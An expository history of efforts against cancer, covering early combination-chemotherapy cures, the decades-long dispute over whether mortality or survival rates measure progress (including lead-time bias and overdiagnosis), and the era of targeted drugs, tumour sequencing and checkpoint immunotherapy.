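In the same years, doctors learned to cure some cancers with drugs that kill dividing cells, without knowing which genes caused those cancers. A single drug usually shrank a cancer for a while, but then resistant cells multiplied and the cancer grew back. Doctors therefore combined drugs that attacked cells in different ways, so that a cell resistant to one might die from another. They chose drugs with different side effects so that patients could tolerate the combination.

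**Childhood acute lymphoblastic leukaemia** is a cancer of immature white blood cells. In the early 1960s, fewer than one in ten children with it survived five years. Drugs could clear the leukaemia from the blood, but it often came back in the brain, which most of the drugs could not reach. In the winter of 1967–68, Donald Pinkel's team at St. Jude hospital in Memphis began a trial that also targeted the brain. They gave a few dozen children vincristine and prednisone to bring about remission, then treated the brain with radiation and injected methotrexate into the spinal fluid. The children then took several drugs for two to three years. About half were cured. Doctors have since adjusted the doses and largely replaced the radiation, and around 90 per cent of children now survive five years.

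**Hodgkin lymphoma** starts in the lymph system. Radiation could already cure it when it had not spread far, but patients with advanced disease almost always died. In 1964 Vincent DeVita and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute began giving these patients a four-drug combination called MOPP. Nitrogen mustard and procarbazine damage DNA, vincristine stops cells from dividing, and prednisone is a steroid that kills lymph cells. In 1970 they reported that the cancer had disappeared completely in 35 of 43 patients. In a larger group followed for longer, roughly half of all those treated were still free of it ten years later. Five-year survival across all stages of the disease was about 40 per cent in the early 1960s and is now close to 90.

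**Testicular cancer** became curable after the Act. Before then, surgeons could often cure it early, but only about one man in ten survived once it had spread widely. Cisplatin, a platinum compound that binds to DNA and prevents a cell from copying it, changed that. Barnett Rosenberg had discovered its effect by accident in the 1960s, when he passed a current through a dish of bacteria and something from the platinum electrodes stopped them dividing. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn at Indiana University began combining cisplatin with two older drugs, vinblastine and bleomycin. The cancer disappeared in nearly three-quarters of the 47 patients he could assess, and more than half were alive and free of it five years later. Today about 95 per cent of men with testicular cancer, across all stages combined, survive five years.

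The first two breakthroughs, in leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease, were not due to the Act. Jonathan Rhoads, who chaired the Institute's advisory board from 1972 to 1979, conceded in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that much of the progress in both diseases came just before the Act and "had generated much of the enthusiasm for it". The Act may deserve some credit for what followed, because the Institute used its new powers to spread these treatments from research hospitals to ordinary ones. Its role in the cure for testicular cancer is harder to judge. The decisive trial came in the Act's third year, but it relied on an accidental discovery of the kind that sceptics in 1971 had said no one could plan.

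Rhoads's remark also helps to explain the campaigners' optimism. They were generalising from the first cancers that drugs could cure, which were likely to be unusually vulnerable. These three cancers were also uncommon. They make up about 1 per cent of new cancers in the United States today, so curing every patient would barely change the national death rate. Success with one did not transfer readily to the others. MOPP did not cure testicular cancer, and treating the brain before any relapse, which was crucial in leukaemia, had no use in most solid tumours.

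### Rauscher's progress report of 1975

In January 1975, about eighteen months before the bicentennial, the Institute's director, Frank Rauscher, published a report titled "Cancer Program is well underway". The Cancer Letter has reprinted it with a commentary by the oncologist Otis Brawley. Rauscher still spoke of "the ultimate conquest of cancer" but gave no date for it. He described a working aim that the programme could make progress on every year without ever finishing: to develop and apply ways to reduce the number of people who got cancer, suffered from it or died of it.

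He emphasized breast cancer most. It was killing 33,000 American women a year, and the death rate had not fallen significantly in 35 years. In one trial, women who had had surgery took either the drug L-PAM or a placebo. Among those who had not reached menopause, the cancer returned within two years in 1 of 30 on the drug and 11 of 37 on the placebo. In a separate screening study, 31,000 women who had physical examinations and mammograms had a third fewer deaths from breast cancer over five years.

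That second result is good evidence because it is based on deaths. Rauscher also relied on weaker evidence from the same study. Mammography alone had found 44 of the cancers, and 43 of those women were alive at the end of the five years, which he took to show that early detection made treatment more effective. But earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival by itself. Brawley writes that "orthodox epidemiology had not yet arrived at NCI" and that the report repeatedly uses early detection and five-year survival as stand-ins for fewer deaths. In the 1980s, researchers would fight over the use of these stand-ins.

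Rauscher was also enthusiastic about a new project to screen up to 270,000 women a year for breast cancer. Brawley calls it an example of putting science into practice too fast, before radiologists and pathologists had the training for it. Two years later, a specialist reviewed 506 very small growths the project had found and judged that 66 were not cancer. Almost all of those 66 women had already had treatment, usually the removal of the breast and the muscle beneath it.

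In the rest of his list, Rauscher took one disease at a time and used a different measure for each. For a type of brain tumour, he reported a median survival of 40 weeks with treatment and 14 without. For Wilms' tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, he gave a three-year survival rate of 60 per cent. For ovarian cancer, he reported that over 70 per cent of patients responded to a four-drug combination. A reader in 1975 could see that several cancers had become more treatable, but could not combine these measures into a single figure for progress against cancer as a whole.

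## The dispute over whether the war was being lost, 1986–2010

In 1986 John Bailar, of the Harvard School of Public Health, and Elaine Smith, of the University of Iowa, published in the New England Journal of Medicine the total that Rauscher's 1975 list had lacked. In *Progress Against Cancer?*, they concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer". The argument that followed was mostly about which figure should count as progress. Congress had left that question open in 1971, and people now judged the same programme a failure or a success depending on which figure they chose.

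### One death rate for every cancer

Bailar and Smith first showed how much the choice of measure mattered.

| Measure | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 1962–82 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Crude mortality per 100,000 | 1962–82 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Age-adjusted mortality per 100,000 | 1962–82 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| Age-adjusted incidence per 100,000 | 1973–81 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
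| Five-year relative survival | Diagnosed 1973–78 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +2.4 points |

Bailar and Smith wrote that one could pick from such a list to convey "any impression from overwhelming success against cancer to disaster". They chose age-adjusted mortality for all cancers combined, partly because combining the cancers prevents anyone from reporting only the ones that suit their case. Deaths are also less sensitive than diagnoses to changes in what doctors call cancer. In 1974, for example, the public learned that the wives of the President and the Vice President had breast cancer, and a campaign promoted mammograms. Recorded cases of breast cancer jumped for a year, but there was no matching change in deaths. Bailar and Smith thought that some of the extra cases were benign or borderline growths that doctors would not have found in another year.

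The National Cancer Institute had recently adopted the same measure for a new goal, to halve age-adjusted cancer mortality by 2000. Unlike the 1971 Act, this goal had a deadline and a measure of success. But the Institute still used survival rates to describe its past progress. Its officials told Congress that five-year survival was about to reach 50 per cent, a figure that depended on using relative survival and left out patients who were not white.

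Colleagues had urged Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer, because cigarettes were driving the total up. Without it, an 8 per cent rise in cancer mortality since 1950 became a 13 per cent fall. Bailar and Smith rejected the idea. They argued that if lung cancer was excluded because its rise had little to do with treatment, stomach and cervical cancer should be excluded too, because their fall also had little to do with treatment. Without all three, the rate was 130.1 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980. It is hard to see a large effect of treatment in those two numbers, so they are a good reply to anyone who credits treatment with lowering the national death rate.

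In the 1986 paper "Progress Against Cancer?", John Bailar and Elaine Smith called 35 years of effort, mostly on improving treatment, "a qualified failure", and wanted research to shift towards prevention. Their main evidence that prevention could work was that the country had reversed the trend in smoking in about twenty years without trying very hard. They acknowledged that the cancer death rate was falling among people under 30, but this group accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of cancer deaths.

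### The replies from the Institute and the clinics

Vincent DeVita, now the Institute's director, had helped to make Hodgkin lymphoma curable. In one of the letters the journal printed in October 1986, he and David Korn of Stanford objected that the data were too old. Many of the people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975, or earlier, when the expanded programme had barely started. Peter Greenwald, who co-edited the Institute's plan for halving mortality, complained to the Los Angeles Times that a single statistic could not sum up work in research, prevention, screening and treatment.

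Bailar and Smith answered that most cancer deaths come within two or three years of diagnosis. The main exception was breast cancer, which caused only 9 per cent of cancer deaths. Any major improvement by 1981 should therefore have been visible in the figures for 1983, they argued, and none was. Their answer did not account for the time doctors take to adopt new treatments. Ezra Greenspan, an oncologist in New York, wrote that chemotherapy after breast surgery began in the mid-1970s but was not in wide use until the 1980s. Nobody could tell from the 1982 death rate whether such treatments would eventually lower it.

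The strongest statistical objection came from Deborah del Junco and John Annegers at the University of Texas. Between 1950 and 1980, cancer mortality had fallen in every five-year age group from 30 to 49 and risen in every group from 50 up. It fell by 31 per cent at ages 30–34 and rose by 21 per cent at ages 65–69. They argued that no single average is valid when mortality falls at some ages and rises at others. Without lung, stomach and cervical cancer, mortality had fallen in all the groups up to 64. They suspected that part of the rise among older people came from better death certificates, because doctors now recorded cancer in deaths they would once have attributed to senility.

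Bailar and Smith replied with absolute numbers. The 31 per cent fall meant about 8 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people aged 30–34, and the 21 per cent rise meant 125 more per 100,000 people aged 65–69. R. P. Wise of the Food and Drug Administration proposed counting the years of life that people lose by dying before 65. On that measure, cancer's toll fell by 4.1 per cent between 1979 and 1984. But the measure leaves out deaths after 65, and Bailar and Smith would not accept such a measure unless the public had understood and agreed to it. The two sides disagreed about how much a death in old age should count, which more data could not have settled.

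David Mann, a doctor in Massachusetts, suggested that success against other diseases had "unmasked" cancer. Death rates from heart disease had fallen by 26 per cent between 1964 and 1979, and from stroke by 42 per cent, so more people were surviving to die of something else. Age adjustment corrects for most of this effect. Someone who avoids a heart attack at 60 and dies of cancer at 75 adds to the cancer deaths at 75, but also to the number of people alive at that age. The rate at 75 rises only if the survivors are more prone to cancer than other people. Some probably are, since smoking causes both diseases, so Mann's effect may be real but is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

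Not every clinician defended the programme. Albert Braverman, an oncologist in Brooklyn, agreed that the facts hardly justified the claim "We are winning". But he thought prevention had the same weakness as treatment, because few cancers other than lung cancer had a cause that anyone knew how to remove. He wanted the money to go to basic research. Jan van Eys, who treated children in Houston and said that "cure is the norm" for them, wanted the same. Four officials of the World Health Organization wrote that the pattern was not unique to America. Between 1960 and 1980, age-adjusted cancer mortality across 28 developed countries had risen by 19 per cent among men and fallen by 2 per cent among women.

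### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

DeVita and many of the clinicians preferred to judge progress by survival rates. But earlier diagnosis can raise these rates without delaying any deaths. If screening found a hundred men's cancers at age 64 instead of 67, and they all still died at 70, their five-year survival rate would rise from zero to 100 per cent.

Statisticians call this **lead-time bias**. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* points out that it distorts the figures even when early treatment helps. If one of those men lives to 71 instead, treatment has added one year to his life, but his survival time has risen from three years to seven.

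**Overdiagnosis**, finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, can inflate survival even more. In an invented example, doctors diagnose 1,000 people with a cancer and 600 die of it within five years, so survival is 40 per cent. A new scan then finds growths in another 1,000 people that look like cancer under the microscope but would never have harmed them. Now 1,400 of the 2,000 patients are alive after five years, so survival has risen to 70 per cent, even though 600 people have still died.

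Bailar and Smith cited randomized trials of lung cancer screening in which doctors found more cancers in the screened group, found them earlier and judged more of them operable. Survival was much higher than in the comparison group, but the number of deaths was almost the same. They also noted that pathologists who examined tissue from old men sometimes found prostate cancer in about a quarter of them, although no more than 1.2 per cent of men were diagnosed with it in a year even at the oldest ages. Most of those growths evidently never behaved like cancer. A blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) later let doctors find many more of them, and the recorded incidence of prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990 with no visible effect on mortality.

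Politicians could easily misuse such figures. In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, then running for President, said his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82 per cent in the United States and would have been 44 per cent under England's "socialized medicine". *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* attributes the difference to screening, which the United States had and Britain did not. The two percentages do not show that American patients lived longer.

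### Did survival and mortality move together?

A biased measure may still be useful if the bias is small. To test whether this was true of five-year survival, Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000), in *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?*, compared changes in survival and mortality between 1950 and 1995 for the 20 most common solid tumours in the United States. If survival had risen because treatment was better, the cancers with the biggest gains in survival should also have had the biggest falls in mortality.

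Five-year survival had risen for all 20 cancers, by between 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer and 50 for prostate cancer. Mortality had fallen for 12 and risen for 8. The correlation between the changes in survival and mortality was 0.00, where −1 would mean that mortality always fell more when survival rose more. Changes in survival and incidence had a correlation of +0.49, as would be expected if doctors were finding more cancers, and milder ones. Welch and colleagues concluded that five-year survival is a fair way to compare treatments in a randomised trial, where it is measured from the same point in both groups, but that its rise over the decades was mainly due to changes in diagnosis.

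Their test had a gap, which the economist Frank Lichtenberg (2010), in *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, tried to close. Leaving aside people who die of a cancer that nobody diagnosed, the death rate is roughly

deaths = new cases × (1 − survival).

If a cancer becomes more common while treatment improves, the two changes can cancel out and leave mortality flat. Lichtenberg compared 24 cancers in the United States and 20 in Australia. Like Welch and colleagues, he found no significant link between survival and mortality when he considered only those two measures. Once he allowed for changes in incidence, the link was significant in both countries. He estimated that higher survival had lowered American cancer mortality by about 15 per cent between 1976 and 2002.

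Non-Hodgkin lymphoma is a good example of what he meant. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, report that its incidence rose from 11 to 20 per 100,000 between 1975 and 2000, and its mortality from 5.6 to 7.9. If patients had fared no better than in 1975, mortality would have reached about 10.2. Deaths per new case fell from 0.51 to 0.40, and five-year survival rose from 47 to 70 per cent.

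But overdiagnosis can produce the same result. In the invented example above, deaths per new case fall from 0.6 to 0.3 even though the scan helps nobody. Maruvka and colleagues conceded this and repeated their analysis using only cancers whose incidence had not risen, where they expected little overdiagnosis. Survival still rose most for the cancers whose deaths per case fell most, with a correlation of −0.77 for American men. This makes it hard to dismiss all the gains in survival as artificial, but it doesn't rule out overdiagnosis altogether, because the true number of cases could have been falling while doctors found more harmless ones. A rise in survival is therefore weak evidence of progress until someone has checked it against deaths.

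### The peak of 1991

The dispute over measures reached the Senate, which asked the Institute to convene a committee on how to assess progress. In 1990 the committee recommended using direct measures, such as mortality, incidence and survival; early signs of change, such as a fall in smoking; and new knowledge that might help later. It treated the direct measures as central. This was sensible advice for running a programme, but it included no test for deciding when the programme had succeeded.

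Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, again used the single death rate to measure progress. They found that age-adjusted mortality rose by 6.0 per cent, from 189.6 in 1970, just before the Act, to 200.9 in 1994. The split by age had persisted, with mortality falling by about a quarter among people under 55 and rising by 15 to 20 per cent among older people. Childhood cancers, which the new drugs had made much less deadly, caused 1,699 of the country's 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993, so curing all of them would hardly have changed the total.

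Bailar and Gornik also found that the long rise had stopped, with the rate peaking at 203.0 in 1991 and then falling by 1.0 per cent in three years. The year before their paper appeared, the National Cancer Institute had calculated a fall of 2.6 per cent. Bailar and Gornik complained that official figures used the age mix of 1940 or 1970 as the standard. Those populations were younger, so they gave more weight to the ages at which mortality was falling. Both sides now used age-adjusted mortality, but their results could still differ depending on which standard population they chose.

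Bailar and Gornik expected the decline to continue, mainly because Americans had been giving up smoking for decades. They saw little sign that better treatment had contributed much, and again called for a shift to prevention, though they admitted there was "no guarantee" it would do better. Bailar suggested in an interview that two-thirds of the Institute's budget should go to prevention. When The Cancer Letter asked how he had arrived at that figure, he called it a "rubber number". He had much better evidence that the results of treatment were disappointing than he had for any particular budget.

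The total cancer death rate peaked in 1991 because deaths from some cancers began falling faster than deaths from others were rising, not because of a discovery or new programme that year. Lung cancer deaths among men, the largest contributor, peaked around 1990, as the generation of men who had smoked most grew old. Breast cancer deaths started to fall in about 1989, and colorectal cancer deaths had been declining for longer. Lung cancer deaths among women kept rising until about 2002.

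### The reanalysis of 2010

With twelve more years of data, Jemal, Ward and Thun of the American Cancer Society reached the opposite conclusion in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (2010). They agreed with Bailar that death rates were the most reliable measure, but thought earlier critics had overlooked how much of the rise in the late twentieth century came from tobacco. Smoking had caused so many extra deaths that it hid the progress against other cancers.

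They analyzed mortality from all cancers and from 19 common types between 1970 and 2006, adjusted to the population of 2000. To find the turning points, they used joinpoint regression, which fits a chain of straight lines to the yearly rates on a logarithmic scale, so each line represents a constant percentage change per year. The method estimates from the data where the lines meet.

| Deaths per 100,000 | 1970 | Peak | 2006 | Change from peak | Change from 1970 |
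|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 249.3 | 279.8 (1990) | 221.1 | −21% | −11% |
| Women | 163.0 | 175.3 (1991) | 153.7 | −12% | −6% |

Mortality had fallen for 15 of the 19 types. To estimate how many deaths the decline had prevented, Jemal and colleagues multiplied the peak year's death rate at each age by the number of people of that age in each later year, then subtracted the actual deaths. This gave 561,400 deaths averted among men and 205,700 among women. These totals depend heavily on using the peak year as the baseline, and would have been smaller with the lower rates of 1970.

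If smoking made the programme look worse than it was before 1990, the fall in smoking made it look better afterwards. Jemal and colleagues give no total without lung cancer, but their figures for men can be used to calculate one. Without lung cancer, the male death rate fell from 189.2 in 1990 to 153.6 in 2006. That is a fall of 19 per cent, close to the 21 per cent with lung cancer included. The decline was therefore not confined to lung cancer, although tobacco causes other cancers too. Part of the fall may also be an artefact, because doctors in the late 1980s probably attributed some deaths to prostate cancer that it had not caused.

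Bailar's papers and the reanalysis were less opposed than their titles suggest. Jemal and colleagues put reductions in smoking first among the causes of the decline, followed by screening and "modest to large" improvements in treatment for particular cancers. They gave treatment more credit than Bailar had, but the decline he predicted in 1997 had happened, partly for the reason he gave. The biggest change was the year in which the data ended. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2000* gives the death rates on a single standard, so the same test can be applied at different dates.

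| Data end in | Deaths per 100,000 | Change from the 1975–79 average |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 (average) | 208.4 | +2.8% |
| 1991 | 215.1 | +6.1% |
| 1994 | 211.7 | +4.4% |
| 2000 | 199.6 | −1.6% |

Bailar and Smith's data ended in 1982 and Bailar and Gornik's in 1994, and in both years the cancer death rate was above its level in the late 1970s. By 2000 it was slightly below that level and 7 per cent below its 1991 peak. The number of Americans dying of cancer, however, kept rising after 1991 because the population grew and aged. The fall in the rate was also too gradual for most people to notice. In *Winning the War on Cancer Imperceptibly*, Boscoe (2019) puts it at 1 to 2 per cent a year and thinks this slow pace is one reason many people still believed the war was being lost.

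The Institute's goal of halving mortality by 2000 is much easier to judge. The rate fell from 211.3 in 1985 to 199.6 in 2000, or between 5 and 6 per cent.

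## How targeted drugs and sequencing multiplied the number of diseases, 1998–2017

The Institute's deadline for halving cancer mortality passed in 2000. In May 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved imatinib, a pill that made many people hopeful again. Novartis sold it as Gleevec. It treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, by blocking the protein made by the one faulty gene that causes the disease.

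### One fused gene and one pill

In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally short chromosome in the cancer cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Until then, according to the National Cancer Institute's *How Imatinib Transformed Leukemia Treatment and Cancer Research*, scientists did not know that changes to DNA could cause cancer. By the mid-1980s they had worked out that pieces of chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped places, which joined part of a gene called *BCR* to a gene called *ABL*.

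The normal ABL protein is a kinase, an enzyme that switches on other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. A healthy cell turns it on and off as needed, but the fused protein is always on, so the cell keeps multiplying. The kinase takes its phosphate from a molecule called ATP, which fits into a pocket on the protein. Imatinib sits in that pocket and keeps ATP out, which stops the growth signal. Healthy cells don't have the fused protein, so the drug does them much less harm than ordinary chemotherapy does.

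Before imatinib, half of patients with chronic myeloid leukemia died within three to five years, according to the review *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*. In January 1995, doctors told Mel Mann, a 37-year-old Army major, that he had three years to live (Lupkin 2026, *How a pill approved 25 years ago transformed cancer treatment*). Brian Druker, an oncologist in Oregon, began the first trial of imatinib in 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day.

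A much larger trial began in 2000, with 1,106 newly diagnosed patients in 16 countries. Half took imatinib and half took the best existing drugs, interferon and cytarabine. After 18 months, doctors could find no dividing cells with the short chromosome in an estimated 76 per cent of the imatinib group and 14.5 per cent of the comparison group, as Hochhaus, Larson and colleagues (2017) report in *Long-Term Outcomes of Imatinib Treatment for Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*. Two-thirds of the comparison group switched to imatinib, typically within ten months, so the trial cannot show directly how many years of life imatinib added.

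The estimated ten-year survival rate in the imatinib group was 83 per cent, but researchers had lost track of 111 of the 553 patients. Hochhaus and colleagues calculated that the rate would be 64 per cent if all 111 had died when last seen, and 84 per cent if all were alive. Even the lower figure is far better than the old prognosis.

Whether this counts as a cure depends on how a cure is defined. Nearly half the group were still taking the trial drug after ten years. In later trials, about half of patients with almost undetectable disease could stop treatment without a relapse, but most people with this leukaemia need it long term.

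### Why people expected more drugs like it

At the news conference for the approval, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson called such targeting "the wave of the future" (CNN 2001). In his department's official version of the remarks, he called imatinib "a proof of principle for molecular targeting in cancer care" (HHS 2001). Many scientists had similar hopes. They already knew dozens of oncogenes, many of which make kinases with a pocket for ATP, and had just published a draft of the human genome. It seemed reasonable to look for the faulty gene in each cancer and then make a drug to block its protein. In 2003 the Institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

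But chronic myeloid leukaemia was an unusually easy target. Nearly every patient has the same fused gene, and in the early phase of the disease that gene causes most of the damage on its own. Common adult cancers usually have several driver mutations, which help a cell multiply. The leukaemia also becomes harder to treat once it has picked up more mutations. *Recommendations of the Canadian Consensus Group*, a set of treatment guidelines, warns that imatinib's results in advanced disease are usually short-lived. Six weeks after the approval, Leff (2001) reported in the trade press that scientists had traced some patients' relapses to new mutations in the fused gene or extra copies of it.

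Chronic myeloid leukemia is also rare, affecting about 5,000 Americans a year, according to the American Society of Hematology's *Chronic Myeloid Leukemia Therapy* (2008). Imatinib showed that a drug could control a cancer by blocking one protein, but its success did not establish how many cancers depended on a single protein.

### The Cancer Genome Atlas

In 2006 the Institute and its sister institute for genome research started The Cancer Genome Atlas, a project to sequence DNA from thousands of tumours and compare it with DNA from the patients' healthy tissue. Most mutations in a tumour are passengers, which do nothing to help it grow. To find the drivers, which do help, researchers look for genes that are mutated more often than chance would produce, or repeatedly at the same few positions.

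The review *Tumor-Agnostic Therapy* reports that an analysis of 3,281 tumours of 12 types found 127 significantly mutated genes. The project's closing analysis, *Comprehensive Characterization of Cancer Driver Genes and Mutations* (Bailey, Tokheim and colleagues, 2018), applied 26 computer programs to 9,423 tumours of 33 types and listed 299 driver genes. Part of the increase came from different methods, but the larger sample also made it possible to detect rarer driver genes.

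Few of these genes matter in many types of cancer. *TP53* was a driver in 27 of the 33 types, and four other genes were drivers in at least 15 each. But of the 258 genes that Bailey and colleagues found systematically, 142 were linked to only one type. The number of drivers per type ranged from 2 in a rare kidney cancer to 55 in cancer of the womb lining.

The most commonly mutated genes were poor targets for drugs like imatinib. Mutations mostly disable *TP53*, a tumour suppressor gene, so there is often no overactive protein to block. *KRAS* is mutated in 84 per cent of pancreatic adenocarcinomas, according to *Mutational landscape of cancer-driver genes across human cancers*, but there was still no drug for its protein, whose smooth surface gives drugs few places to bind. Rarely mutated genes were also limited as targets, because a drug for one of them helps few patients.

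Patients with the same diagnosis also had different combinations of mutated genes. *Next generation sequencing in cancer research and clinical application*, a review, reports that researchers found 73 combinations among 100 breast cancers. One drug can sometimes help patients whose other mutations differ, so each combination probably doesn't need its own treatment. If it did, there would be almost as many diseases as patients. Bailey and colleagues found a possible target for treatment in 57 per cent of tumours, though it takes much more work to get from a possible target to a drug that works.

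### Different mutations in one tumour

The Atlas mostly relied on one sample from each tumour. In *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Branched Evolution Revealed by Multiregion Sequencing* (2012), Gerlinger, Rowan and colleagues checked whether one sample was enough. They studied four patients whose kidney cancer had spread. For two of them, they sequenced the protein-coding DNA from many parts of the tumour and from places it had spread to.

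The team classified 128 mutations in the first patient. Only 40 were in every region, 59 in several, and 29 in just one. A single biopsy would have found about 70 mutations, or 55 per cent of the total. Across the two patients, 63 to 69 per cent of mutations were missing from at least one region. The tumours had grown like a branching tree, with early mutations in the trunk and later ones in separate branches. The team had given the patients the drug everolimus before surgery, but samples from the first patient showed that the main branches were there before treatment.

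Some of the differences could mislead a doctor. A set of gene activity measurements that researchers use to predict how a patient will fare gave a good prognosis in one part of the first patient's tumour and a bad one in another. Three separate mutations had also disabled the same gene, *SETD2*, in different regions, so the branches had become more alike in that respect even as they diverged genetically.

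Two sequenced patients are too few to show how common this is, and many differences within tumours involve only passenger mutations. A drug that targets a mutation in the trunk may still work throughout the tumour. But *Dissecting cancer evolution at the macro-heterogeneity and micro-heterogeneity scale* reports that, in a later study of ten kidney tumours, on average more than two-thirds of driver mutations also varied within a tumour. All ten tumours had damage to a gene called *VHL*, which is a reason to look for drugs that counter its loss.

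Variation within tumours helps explain why targeted drugs so often stop working. A metastasis big enough to show on a scan has billions of cells, and by some estimates thousands of them already resist any given drug. Combinations of drugs had overcome resistance in childhood leukaemia, but for most of the new targets doctors had one drug or none.

### How lung cancer became several diseases

Until the early 2000s, doctors divided lung cancers mainly by how the cells looked under a microscope. Most patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, by far the most common kind, received similar chemotherapy. In 2003 the FDA approved gefitinib, a pill that blocks a growth-signal receptor called EGFR, for patients whose chemotherapy had failed. Tumours shrank substantially in only about one patient in ten, but some of those patients improved dramatically.

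A team in Boston found the reason in 2004. Eight of nine patients who had responded to gefitinib had mutations in the *EGFR* gene, compared with none of seven who had not responded. A trial in East Asia then compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 patients, most of whom had never smoked. Among those with an *EGFR* mutation, 71 per cent responded to gefitinib and 47 per cent to chemotherapy. Among those without one, the figures were 1 and 24 per cent. People with the same diagnosis therefore needed different treatments, depending on whether they had a mutation.

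Other subgroups followed. The response rates below are the shares of patients whose tumours shrank substantially. They come from separate trials, so they are not a ranking of the drugs.

| Change in the tumour | Approximate share of US lung adenocarcinomas | Drug | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EGFR* mutation | 15% | Gefitinib | 71% |
| *ALK* fusion | 5% | Crizotinib (approved 2011) | 57% |
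| *ROS1* fusion | 1–2% | Crizotinib (approved for this use 2016) | 72% |
| *BRAF* V600E mutation | 1–2% | Dabrafenib with trametinib (approved 2017) | 63% |

The drugs worked well in these subgroups, but the subgroups together made up less than a quarter of patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer. A larger group had *KRAS* mutations, for which there was no approved targeted drug in 2017. Few of the patients who responded were cured. Tumours with *EGFR* mutations typically started growing again after about a year, and in roughly half of these cases the gene had acquired one particular extra mutation. The FDA approved another drug, osimertinib, for these patients in 2015. By then a doctor might need to know a cancer's current mutations as well as those it had at diagnosis.

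### What different cancers still had in common

More knowledge divided lung cancer into more diseases, but it can also reveal what cancers have in common. In 2000, the biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg argued that many different mutations gave cancer cells the same six abilities, which they called **hallmarks**. Cancer cells make their own growth signals, ignore signals to stop, avoid programmed death, divide without limit, attract blood vessels and invade other tissue. In 2011 they added two more: changing how the cell uses energy and escaping the immune system.

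If all cancers need the same abilities, a drug that removes one of those abilities might work against many cancers. Bevacizumab, which blocks a signal that tumours use to attract blood vessels, was an early test. Adding it to chemotherapy lengthened median survival in advanced colorectal cancer from 15.6 to 20.3 months. The FDA later approved it for several other cancers, but withdrew its approval for breast cancer in 2011 because it had not helped patients live longer. The drug worked against more than one cancer, but its benefits were modest. One likely reason is that a hallmark describes what a cell can do, and a cell may have several ways of doing it.

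Imatinib carried over better to another cancer, partly by luck. It also blocks a kinase called KIT, and mutations in the *KIT* gene drive most gastrointestinal stromal tumours, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. According to California Healthline's *FDA Approves New Treatment for Leukemia*, this cancer was usually incurable if surgery failed. In a trial of 147 patients with advanced disease, imatinib shrank the tumours substantially in 54 per cent. The FDA also approved it in 2008 for use after surgery. More than nine in ten patients who took it were still free of cancer after a median of 14 months, according to its maker, Novartis (2008), though that is a short follow-up.

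**Checkpoint drugs** reached many more cancers because they act on the immune system. Immune cells called T cells have a receptor, PD-1, that works as a brake. Some tumours carry a protein that activates it, and the drugs are antibodies that prevent this. In an early trial of one such drug, nivolumab, reported in 2012, tumours shrank substantially in 28 per cent of patients with melanoma, 27 per cent with kidney cancer and 18 per cent with non-small-cell lung cancer. No patients with colorectal or prostate cancer responded. In a later trial, 20 of 23 patients with Hodgkin lymphoma responded.

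Many of these responses lasted for years, which was unusual in advanced cancer, but most patients did not respond. Around the Act's fiftieth anniversary, Memorial Sloan Kettering estimated that one-third of people with cancer were receiving immunotherapy. Alyson Haslam and Vinay Prasad estimated that in 2018 about 44 per cent of Americans with cancer were eligible for a checkpoint drug and about 12 per cent would respond to one.

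Whether a patient responds to checkpoint drugs depends partly on a fault found in cancers of different organs. Tumours with this fault, called mismatch repair deficiency, cannot repair copying errors in their DNA. Their many extra mutations produce more abnormal proteins for T cells to recognise. In a 2015 trial of another checkpoint drug, pembrolizumab, 4 of 10 patients whose colorectal cancers had the fault responded, compared with none of 18 whose colorectal cancers did not have it.

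In May 2017 the FDA approved pembrolizumab for advanced solid tumours with mismatch repair deficiency if other treatments had failed. It was the agency's first approval of a cancer drug based on a tumour marker rather than the organ where the cancer started. The evidence came from 149 patients with 15 types of cancer. Forty per cent of them responded, including 36 per cent of those with colorectal cancer and 46 per cent of the rest, though most of the other cancer types had only a few patients each.

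The organ where a cancer starts can still matter when tumors share a marker. About half of melanomas with the *BRAF* V600E mutation shrink substantially when treated with vemurafenib. In a trial of the same drug in 21 patients with colorectal cancer and *BRAF* V600 mutations, only one responded. Colorectal cancer cells tend to restart the blocked growth signal through EGFR, which melanoma cells mostly lack. Grouping patients by gene worked in the pembrolizumab trials but would have been misleading here, and researchers could only learn this by testing the drugs.

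### Counting the parts

The campaigners of 1969 told Nixon that drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer, or 2 per cent, but nobody could have known then how many separate diseases there were to cure. *EGFR* and *ALK* lung cancers were presumably already different diseases in 1971, but doctors had no test to tell them apart and no drug for which the difference mattered.

If a list of diseases grows while doctors work through it, a steady pace can look like a slowdown. Suppose the list starts with ten diseases, and doctors cure two in the first decade. At that pace, the other eight will take 40 years. In the second decade they cure two more, but they also discover that one of the remaining six is really seven diseases. Now twelve are left, so the expected time to finish has risen from 40 years to 60, even though the doctors are curing diseases as fast as before.

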